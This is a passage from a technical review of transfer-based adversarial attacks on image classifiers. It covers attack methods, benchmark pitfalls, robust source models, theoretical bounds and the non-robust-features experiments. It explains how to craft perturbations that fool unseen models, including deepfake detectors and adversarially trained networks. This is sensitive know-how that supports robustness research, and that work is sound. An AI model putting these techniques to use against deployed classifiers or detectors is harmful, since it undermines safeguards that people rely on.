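Here ‖∇loss‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The attack then moves each pixel value in the direction given by the sign of g_new. Directions that keep changing sign largely cancel in the total, leaving mostly those that recur from step to step, which are less likely to be local quirks of the source model. A refinement called VMI-FGSM adjusts each gradient towards the average over nearby images and raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%.

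Attackers can also compute each gradient on a randomly transformed copy of the image. The Diverse Inputs Method randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. The perturbation then has to work at many scales and positions, so it cannot depend on one exact alignment with the source model's filters. This method's success rate on ViT was 27.5%, compared with 54.3% for shuffling and rotating blocks of the image and 63.2% for L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations and had the highest average success rate in the benchmark.

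Some attacks look for a flat optimum. Suppose the source's loss has a narrow peak at the altered image. The target's loss may have a similar peak in a slightly different place, so the altered image misses it. If the peak is broad, a small mismatch matters less. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that keeps the loss high even after the least favourable small change n:

maximise over δ the [ minimum over small n of loss(x + δ + n) ]

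MEF approximates this by sampling images around the current one, and reached 68.4% on ViT. RAP, an earlier attack with a similar objective, reached only 23.8%, so how an attack searches for flat optima matters a lot. Researchers have also derived bounds that link flatness to transfer, which the next section explains.

A perturbation made using several source models has to work on all of them, so it cannot depend on the peculiarities of one. A momentum attack on four convolutional networks at once had success rates of 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin, about twice the rates from attacking ResNet-50 alone. ViT may have remained hard to fool because the perturbation can still depend on features the four networks share as convolutional networks.

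The remaining attacks disrupt the source model's internal features instead of its final output, train a second network to generate perturbations, or modify the source model itself. DRA, an example of the last kind, fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the directions in which real images of a class become more or less common. Its attack success rate on ViT was 75.3%.

Many of the strongest attacks average gradients over several copies of an image at every step, so ten of their steps can take far more computation than ten steps of a basic attack. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses, since some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

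### What the success rates include

The budget of 16/255 is four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, and people notice many perturbations of that size. A separate group, Wang, Zheng and colleagues, repeated some of the attacks with a smaller budget in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). They used 500 images that every model classified correctly, an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, and three newer undefended networks as targets. The table gives average success rates on the targets.

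| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

At 4/255, MEF still fooled the source model on every image and OPS on 96.4%. When the attacks had to produce a chosen label within the smaller budget, OPS succeeded on 0.3% of the images and the other attacks on none.

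Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that high rates at 16/255 may come from distortion that would make any model less accurate, rather than from weaknesses the models share. Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, because PGD had the same budget and rarely fooled the targets. But OPS and MEF may use that budget to damage the image's content more effectively. Targeted tests are a better check, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular label out of 1,000. The 11.7% targeted rate for OPS is therefore good evidence of a shared weakness, while the much higher untargeted rates are harder to interpret.

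Another problem with the February benchmark is that Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including errors the target would make on the unaltered image. This matters most for the adversarially trained target. One-step, ten-step and momentum attacks scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% on it, although their scores on VGG-16 ranged from 36.5% to 57.9%. No attack scored below 38.4% on the adversarially trained model. These similar scores suggest that it gets almost 40% of the images wrong without any attack.

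Other adversarially trained models have error rates of about this size. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to resist small perturbations, and it misclassified 39.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. If the benchmark's target has a clean error rate of 39%, the plain ten-step attack fools it on only about 1% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, and OPS, which scored 60.9%, fools it on about 36%. Clean errors inflate the success rates of targeted attacks much less, because the wrong label is seldom the one the attacker chose. OPS produced the chosen label on this target 45.2% of the time, and no other targeted attack exceeded 0.3%.

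The target model was also not trained to withstand such large perturbations. Its training method comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), in which Wong, Rice and Kolter trained their ImageNet models for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, distinguish success rates calculated over all images, over images the target classifies correctly before the attack, and over images both source and target classify correctly. The choice can change a result by several points. In one of their experiments, random resizing raised the success rate of attacks from an ordinary source model by 14.6 points over all images and by 18.0 points over only those the target had classified correctly.

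Weak comparisons have also made some attacks look better than they are. In the February benchmark, VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7% across all 13 models. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, ten had a lower average, and four of those did no better than plain momentum (38.3%). Wang and colleagues add that several papers on attacks that transform the input compared them only with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. They also criticise tests that don't save the altered image as an ordinary file, because saving rounds the pixel values and real attackers usually have to submit a file.

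### Related architectures and shared pretraining

An attack usually transfers better to a network that resembles its source. Examples made on ResNet-50 with a momentum attack fooled the three other convolutional networks 37% to 58% of the time and the four transformers 15% to 28% of the time. But some networks are also easier to fool in general. Examples made on ViT with the TGR attack fooled VGG-16 more often (80.3%) than Swin (75.1%), although Swin, like ViT, is a transformer and VGG-16 is a convolutional network.

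Training many models that differ in known ways can separate these effects. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors to classify pictures of faces as genuine or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. In pretraining, the models were first trained on a different task, either classifying ImageNet photographs or recognising faces.

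They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images within an L∞ budget of 8/255 to make detectors classify them as genuine, then tested the adversarial examples made against each detector on the other 59. They counted only images that the target had originally classified as manipulated. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, and the other was a Carlini–Wagner attack that averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, much like the transformed-input methods above.

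For each property, the study compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the success rate.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
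| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. Sharing an exact architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training images mattered most for the other attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture respond similarly to small changes in the input, and those trained on the same data learn some of the same cues, but they did not measure either directly. They trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results vary between training runs.

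The effect of pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from a pretrained model that anyone can download. An attacker who starts from the same model may get a much better source model for transfer attacks without knowing anything about the developer's own training data.

Averages over many sources can make a target look safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues found that the average success rate across all source-target pairs was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack, although both succeeded on nearly every image when source and target were the same. They then excluded sources that had the target's exact architecture or whose training images included all the manipulated images used to train the target. On average, 64.5% of the images still had a perturbation from at least one remaining source that fooled the target.

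That figure is an upper bound, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to learn which perturbation works. The permitted sources could also share the target's pretraining, which was the strongest factor for one of the attacks. Many of the detectors were also mediocre. On average, they scored a manipulated picture above a genuine one from the same mixed test set only 75.3% of the time, and weaker detectors may be easier to fool.

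### Adversarially trained sources

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but it can also make the model a better source for attacks on other models. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50 source models adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. They used each source to compute targeted examples for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ limit of 16/255. The table gives the share of examples that received the chosen label.

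| L2 budget in the source's training | Xception | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 45.9% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1 is tiny for an ImageNet photograph, but it raised the success rate on ViT more than eightfold. With a budget of 1, the rates rose further on the two transformers (ViT and CLIP) but fell on the two convolutional networks (Xception and DenseNet-121). Springer and colleagues suggest that a strongly robust source is insensitive to many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks computed on it don't change those patterns. A slightly robust source would still use enough of them for its attacks to transfer.

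Awad and colleagues extended the comparison to robust targets. They used four architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each. Their untargeted attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over darker versions of each image, again with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
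|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Examples from ordinary sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Examples from adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The first row matters because the two groups of targets start from different accuracies. Ordinary targets lost 58% of their accuracy to attacks from ordinary sources and 66% to attacks from adversarially trained ones, a modest difference. Adversarially trained targets lost 25% to attacks from ordinary sources and 80% to attacks from other adversarially trained models. The main finding is therefore that adversarially trained models are good sources for attacks on each other.

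Exceptions occurred when the source was a smaller version of the target. Attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, and attacks from an adversarially trained one reduced it to 12.0%. The attacker's budget was eight times the 2/255 that Awad and colleagues used in training, so the collapse of the robust targets is weak evidence of how they would perform against smaller perturbations.

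The July 2026 experiments by Wang, Zheng and colleagues covered both perturbation sizes. At 16/255, plain PGD with an adversarially trained Swin as the source model fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. OPS had a lower rate with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, so the choice of source model can matter more than the sophistication of the attack.

At 4/255, the advantage was much smaller. PGD examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and 0.4% transferred in the other direction, so sharing an architecture evidently did not help much when training differed. Among four robust classifiers of different architectures, PGD examples transferred 5.8% of the time on average, roughly a fifth of the 30% or so success rate of white-box attacks on the same classifiers. OPS examples transferred at about the same rate, 5.9%, which suggests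 that robust models share some weaknesses that an attack can find without special methods.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found far more transfer between purifiers, programs meant to remove perturbations from an image before it reaches the classifier. Perturbations computed through one purifier succeeded against eight others and an unprotected classifier 80.4% of the time at 4/255. But every system in this test used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had full access to the part that assigns the label. An attacker who did not know the classifier would probably succeed less often.

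Methods that improve transfer from ordinary source models can also reduce it from robust ones. Jiang and Chen attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarial examples made on two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, with and without random resizing. Resizing raised the ordinary source's average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% but lowered the robust source's from 76.0% to 65.7%. They suggest that resizing helps by averaging out noise in the gradient, and that a robust model's gradient already has little noise. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, though with only a slight gain for the ordinary source, but not on CIFAR-100. Where the pattern holds, a tester who uses resizing with a robust source will overestimate how well the target resists transferred attacks.

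## Mathematical accounts of transfer

Adversarial examples transfer over 90% of the time between some pairs of models and almost never between others. Several groups have derived formulas that relate the transfer rate to properties of the two models. The simplest case is a pair of linear models, which allows an exact calculation of a transferred attack's effect.

### Two linear models

Suppose models A and B are both linear, with weights w_A and w_B. An attacker who knows only w_A wants to lower B's score. The strongest L2 attack on A moves the input a distance ε in the direction opposite to w_A. This lowers B's score by

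ε‖w_B‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w_A and w_B. An attack computed on B itself would lower the score by ε‖w_B‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

Suppose B's label changes once its score has fallen by 0.5, and ‖w_B‖ = 1. The attacker then needs the following budgets:

| Cosine between w_A and w_B | L2 budget needed to fool B |
|---|---|
| 1 (attack computed on B itself) | 0.5 |
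| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 |
| 0.018 (typical of two random directions in 3,072 dimensions) | about 28 |

A perturbation of length 28 would ruin the picture, since an all-black and an all-white 32 × 32 colour image are only about 55 apart. The cosine of two random directions is also negative half the time, in which case the attack raises B's score. Small perturbations can therefore transfer reliably only if the two models have something in common.

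The example also shows why an attacker should use the whole budget. Suppose A's label also changes at a distance of 0.5 and the cosine is 0.9. The smallest perturbation that fools A lowers B's score by only 0.45, which is not enough to fool B. A perturbation of length 0.6 lowers it by 0.54 and fools both models.

For an L∞ attack, the signs of the weights matter most. If all of B's weights have the same magnitude, the fraction of the effect that transfers is the share of weights whose signs match minus the share whose signs differ. For example, if 65% of the signs match, 30% of the effect transfers.

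### From weights to gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this calculation to other models with the linear approximation that FGSM uses, in which gradients take the place of weights. An L2 attack computed on the source model raises the target model's loss by approximately

ε · S · R

where S is the length of the target's loss gradient and R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the source's and the target's gradients. A large S means that the target is easy to attack from any well-aligned source. R is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers, as in the linear example.

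A third quantity, V, does not come from the formula. It is the variance of the source model's loss at a given point across retrainings on different samples of the same kind of data. If V is high, the attack may find a peak in the loss that exists only in this particular source model.

To test the three quantities, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits each. They used five kinds of model with gradients, including linear support vector machines (SVMs) and small neural networks, and trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each.

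Gradient alignment predicted transfer well. Across all pairs, R had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the target's error rate under the transferred attack to its error rate under a white-box attack. In a second experiment, on Android malware detectors, the correlation was 0.69. Measuring R takes little compute because it requires two gradients per input and no attack.

S and V predicted vulnerability and transfer only when the models compared were of the same kind. Within each kind, the strongly regularised version always had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. For linear SVMs with an L2 budget of 1, the error rate was 19% with strong regularisation and 96% with weak. But logistic regression had the largest gradients without being the easiest kind to attack. Within each kind, attacks also transferred less well from the version whose loss varied more. Averaged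 over all targets, with a budget of 2, attacks from the weakly regularised SVM caused errors on 22% of the digits, and attacks from the strongly regularised one caused errors on 69%.

The alignments suggest a reason for this difference. Two weakly regularised SVMs trained on different digits had an average alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones. This fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that weak regularisation lets a linear classifier adapt to chance patterns in its training data. Such patterns differ between training sets, so they can make a model vulnerable without making its adversarial examples transfer.

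Adversarial examples can also transfer to models that have no gradients. Demontis and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine many decision trees. Even at the smallest perturbation budget they tested, the forests misclassified about half of the digits. One tree, for example, checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it easily crosses thresholds like this one. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features.

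The neural networks in these experiments had only two hidden layers. In large image networks at the usual perturbation budgets, the loss is far from linear, as the gap between one-step and ten-step attacks shows. R measured at the original image is therefore only a rough guide to where an attack with many steps will end.

### Counting shared directions

The gradient is the best direction for an attack, but other directions may work too. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues asked how many perpendicular directions can each cause an error, and how many of those directions transfer between models.

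The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If a direction needs a cosine of at least α to cause an error, at most 1/α² of these directions can do so. In the linear example, a perturbation of length 2 has to lower B's score by 0.5, so it needs a cosine of 0.25, and up to 16 mutually perpendicular directions can each fool B. Doubling the perturbation's length would quadruple this limit.

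Tramèr and colleagues constructed sets of mutually perpendicular perturbations for two fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, with an L2 budget of 5. They found an average of 44 perturbations per digit that fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target network. Random mixtures of the perturbations, rescaled to length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The adversarial examples therefore fill a large connected region, much of which the two networks share.

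The shared region was much smaller for two convolutional networks. On average, 15 directions fooled the source model and only two of them transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the target model 63% of the time. The perturbation budget was also large, since a logistic regression model changed its answer once digits had moved a distance of about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class.

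They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. The boundary of a fully connected source network was 1.64 from a typical digit along the adversarial direction. The boundary of a similar target network was on average only 0.32 away from the source's, or 0.63 if the target had undergone an early form of adversarial training. A perturbation slightly longer than needed to fool the source will therefore usually fool both.

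Tramèr and colleagues showed with a counterexample that adversarial examples do not always transfer between accurate but vulnerable models. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A linear classifier cannot use this cue, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and identify the class from the sign of the product.

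Both classifiers remained easy to fool after training on the altered images, but their adversarial examples no longer transferred. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic classifier, and the usual perturbation fooled only the linear one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. Two models can thus learn different weaknesses from the same images, so adversarial examples may not transfer between them even when both are vulnerable.

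### Bounds from alignment and smoothness

Gradients at the original input do not determine how the loss changes further away. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore limit how fast the gradient can change. They call a model β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d never changes the loss gradient by more than βd. A linear score has β = 0.

For a targeted L2 attack, they proved that the probability of transfer between models A and B is at most

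(L_A + L_B) / (ℓ − εg(1 + √((1 + s)/2)) − βε²)

L_A and L_B are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label on any unaltered input. The greatest gradient length is g, and the highest gradient alignment at any input is s. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. It appears because a perturbation can point midway between them. Suppose two linear models, A and B, have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. An attack computed on A alone leaves B's score unchanged, but a perturbation midway between the two attack directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If each model's label changes once its score falls by 0.5, a budget of 0.71 is enough to fool both models, even though their gradients are perpendicular.

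Gradient alignment has little effect on this bound. For example, when L_A + L_B = 0.1, ℓ = 3, g = 1, ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the maximum probability of transfer is 5.7% with perfectly aligned gradients and 5.3% with perpendicular ones. If β is 10 instead, the denominator is negative in both cases and the bound gives no guarantee.

Yang and colleagues also derived a lower bound on transfer, which rises with the lowest alignment at any input. The bound is too weak to be of much use, since it is never above zero even for two identical models, where every successful attack transfers. Both bounds assume that β is finite. This assumption fails for networks built with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, because their gradients jump from one value to another.

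The theory is more useful as a guide to training. Two jagged decision boundaries can run close together even when the models' gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, so making the gradients perpendicular may do little to reduce transfer unless the models are also smooth. Yang and colleagues tested this on ensembles of CIFAR-10 networks, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. An ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients perpendicular had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Adding a penalty on large gradients around each training image raised this to 50.5%. These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, and small gradients make each member harder to attack anyway, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from reduced transfer.

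Researchers disagree about whether a smoother target is safer. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, argue that a less smooth target resists transferred attacks better, because its gradients align less with those of a typical smooth source. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, lower learning rates made networks less smooth and improved robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%. They present a version of the bound above as support, but a less smooth target raises the limit there unless alignment falls enough to compensate. Alignment has only a small effect in that formula. The product S · R explains the finding better. Making a target less smooth can increase its gradient length S while reducing the alignment R, so transfer may rise or fall. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments on digits, targets with weaker regularisation tended to be slightly easier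 to fool.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, use gradient misalignment as a defence. They place small filters in front of an existing classifier and train them so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. They claim that the success of an attack transferred from one filter to another is at most proportional to the square of the cosine between the gradients, but they only sketch a proof. Their argument starts from the same linear approximation, which makes the transferred effect proportional to the cosine itself, so at a cosine of 0.3, 30% of the effect transfers rather than 9%.

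### Perturbations that leave the data

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, wanted to explain why examples computed on an inaccurate source can still fool an accurate target. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In their model, a classifier's score is the product of two factors. The first is positive near the images it has learned as one class and negative near those of the other. The second depends only on the distance d from the data surface:

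(r − d) / (r + d)

This factor is positive near the surface and negative more than r away from it. A perturbation that moves an image further than r from the surface therefore flips the sign of the score and changes the label.

Suppose two classifiers have the same second factor, but the source has learned some of the classes wrongly. Moving an image off the surface still reverses both classifiers' answers, whatever those answers were. Chen and Liu proved that, under these conditions, all the source's adversarial examples for images in the regions it has learned transfer to the other classifier.

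The proof requires both models to have exactly the same second factor, so it assumes the similarity that needs explaining. The mathematical model also treats all directions away from the surface alike. Random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions points almost entirely away from a low-dimensional surface, so it should fool the classifier about as well as an attack of the same length. But real networks resist random noise far better than they resist attacks.

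A second theorem concerns curvature. If the surface folds tightly compared with r, an image that moves away from one part of it approaches another, and the second factor may never become negative. Chen and Liu suggest this is why transferred attacks had low success rates, but the best recent attacks fool even quite different architectures over 90% of the time.

They also tried to extend the results to ReLU networks that approximate these classifiers, but could prove only that a transferred perturbation removes most of the target's confidence, not that it changes the label.

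### What flatness guarantees

The theory behind attacks that look for a flat optimum treats them like ordinary training, with source models in place of training data and target models in place of new data.

The simplest argument has two steps and relies on two definitions. The attack loss is a number that is low when a model is confidently wrong. Sharpness is the largest increase in the source model's attack loss within a small distance of the altered image.

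1. Anywhere within that distance, failure on the source is at most its value at the altered image plus the sharpness.
2. If failure on the target never differs from failure on the source by more than D, failure on the target is at most the value at the altered image plus the sharpness plus D.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, derive a bound of this form on the target's average failure near the altered image. At the altered image itself, the second step alone gives a tighter limit, the failure on the source plus D, where D measures how much the two models differ. This limit has no sharpness term, so the bound does not show that flatness helps there. The bound also sets no limit on D.

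Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, proved a more detailed bound for an attacker with K source models drawn at random from some distribution of models. With failure measured from 0 to 1, the average failure on target models is, with high probability, at most the sum of

- the average failure on the K sources,
- the sharpness of that average,
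- a penalty for the difference between the source and target distributions, measured only on adversarial examples that work well on the sources, and
- a sampling term, which shrinks as K grows.

This bound connects flatness to transfer. An attacker with few source models cannot be sure that their average represents the whole distribution, and the sharpness helps limit the possible error. But the sampling term grows with the number of pixels. For ten source models, 224 × 224 colour images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a neighbourhood of L2 radius 1, the part that depends on image size is about 4. Failure cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information in this case. Reducing this part below 1 would take about 150 source models. A larger neighbourhood also reduces it, but can only increase the sharpness.

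The penalty for the difference between source and target models is a greater problem, because an attacker cannot calculate it without access to the targets. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing sources with varied weaknesses, in the hope that they resemble the unknown target. Their attack, which combines varied sources with a search for flatness, outperformed 23 earlier attacks.

An attack's success in practice is not strong evidence for the theory behind it. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to avoid what they call deceptive flatness, where the loss is level around the altered image but drops sharply nearby. The attack computed from their theoretical objective tended to move in the wrong direction after several steps. It worked much better once they added the gradients at three nearby points, a change they justified by intuition and experiment. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability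 by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that flatness is useless if the loss is low throughout the region, so an attack has to balance flatness with high loss.

### Where the alignment comes from

These accounts describe the conditions under which attacks transfer, but they mostly take the similarity between models as given. For example, a researcher who measures an alignment of 0.8 between two networks can predict that attacks will transfer, but cannot explain from that measurement why networks with different parameters and training images are so well aligned.

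Tramèr and colleagues offer a partial explanation of transfer for simple models. They averaged the MNIST images of 3s and of 7s, then shifted each image a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. This attack uses no source model. People could still read the digits, though some contained a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
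|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The researchers found that linear and quadratic classifiers were accurate on this task only if their weights pointed partly along the difference between the class averages. Accurate models of these types therefore have this direction in common, even if they were trained on entirely different images. The researchers also proved that the shift must fool a model some of the time if its internal features roughly preserve this direction. The condition held for the first three models but not for the convolutional network, which still classified about three quarters of the shifted digits correctly. The difference between class averages is therefore unlikely to explain most of the transfer between deep image networks.

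## Experiments on features in the training data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks transfer because networks with different parameters can learn the same patterns from the same kind of photographs. They argued that photographs contain patterns that mean nothing to people but predict the correct label, on new images as well as on the training images. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label. If a small perturbation can reverse such a pattern, the perturbation will mislead every network that relies on that pattern.

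This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images, which Szegedy and colleagues observed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), because separate samples of the same kind of photograph contain the same patterns. Tramèr and colleagues found that two networks share adversarial directions, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these directions are such patterns. The same idea would account for gradient alignment.

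### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, where ρ > 0. It then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
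- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for γ > 0, if the average of the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) that any permitted perturbation can produce is at least γ. It still points to the correct class on average after the worst possible attack.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

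A feature that measures an image's position along one direction is fragile if images vary little in that direction. If their standard deviation there is σ, an L2 perturbation of length ε can move the feature by ε/σ and so reduce its usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. For ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, usefulness falls to 0.2 when σ = 5 and to −0.7 when σ = 0.5.

Tanay and Griffin had also attributed adversarial examples to directions of low variance in the data, but they thought networks use these directions because of overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues claim that some of these directions do predict the label.

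They analyse a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. Suppose the class averages are at +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at +0.1 and −0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second direction is the better predictor, because its averages are four standard deviations apart instead of two. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by the variance to get its weights, which are 1 and 40. A perturbation of only 0.2 moves an image from one class average to the other in the second direction, so this classifier is vulnerable even though it has not overfitted.

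In the same model, adversarial training has approximately the effect of replacing each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weight on the low-variance direction drops from 40 times the other weight to about 6 times. The classifier becomes more robust by relying less on its best predictor, which may be one reason why defended networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images.

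### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every useful clue was supposed to be non-robust:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class t for each training image.
3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network classifies it as t.
4. Replace the image's correct label with t.
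5. Train a new network on the perturbed images and their new labels, in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A clear photograph of a cat might have the label "deer", and a person could not learn what a deer looks like from such images. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the target class t at random for each image. In the other, they gave each image the label of the next class on the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all deer were labelled "dog".

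They repeated the experiment, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

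Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned a good deal about the correct classes from the perturbations. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups. Unless the researchers balanced the groups, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

Fixed relabelling is the stricter test, although its accuracies are lower. The new network can fit its training set by learning either to label anything that looks like a cat "deer" or to recognise the faint pattern that made the original network classify a cat image as "deer". On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the first rule gives "deer", while the faint pattern gives "cat". The researchers therefore scored the CIFAR-10 network against both the correct and the shifted labels. They also repeated the procedure with perturbations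 computed on an adversarially trained network.

| Network used to compute the perturbations | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, the new network relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible animals, although the visible animals also predicted the training labels. The reverse happened when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's answer, so the images contained little evidence of the new class.

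### Leaks, mixtures and copies

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the experiment in August 2019, with replies by the original team. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that random relabelling does not fully exclude robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to these features.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how a robust feature can leak into the relabelled data. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by only 0.1, so the feature is robust. After random relabelling, it averages 0 for both labels, but the attack then shifts the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A new network can learn from that slight difference. Under fixed relabelling, a dog labelled "cat" has a value of −0.9,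 which is still negative, as it is for dogs, so the leak cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy.

Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), shows that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even when its fragile part predicts nothing. An example is the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one. The sum still predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse it through the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but they point out that such mixtures could not have produced their results, because the attack would have reversed only the useless part and a network trained on the relabelled images would have learned nothing that helped on the test set.

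Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one, and showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images that another model has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying parameters, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, but they agreed that it copies features. For example, a mediocre model may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A new model trained on its labels will learn the same association, which helps on real test images only if frogs do tend to appear against green backgrounds. Copying a pattern that held only in the training images would not have raised test accuracy, so Wallace's comment is compatible with the features account.

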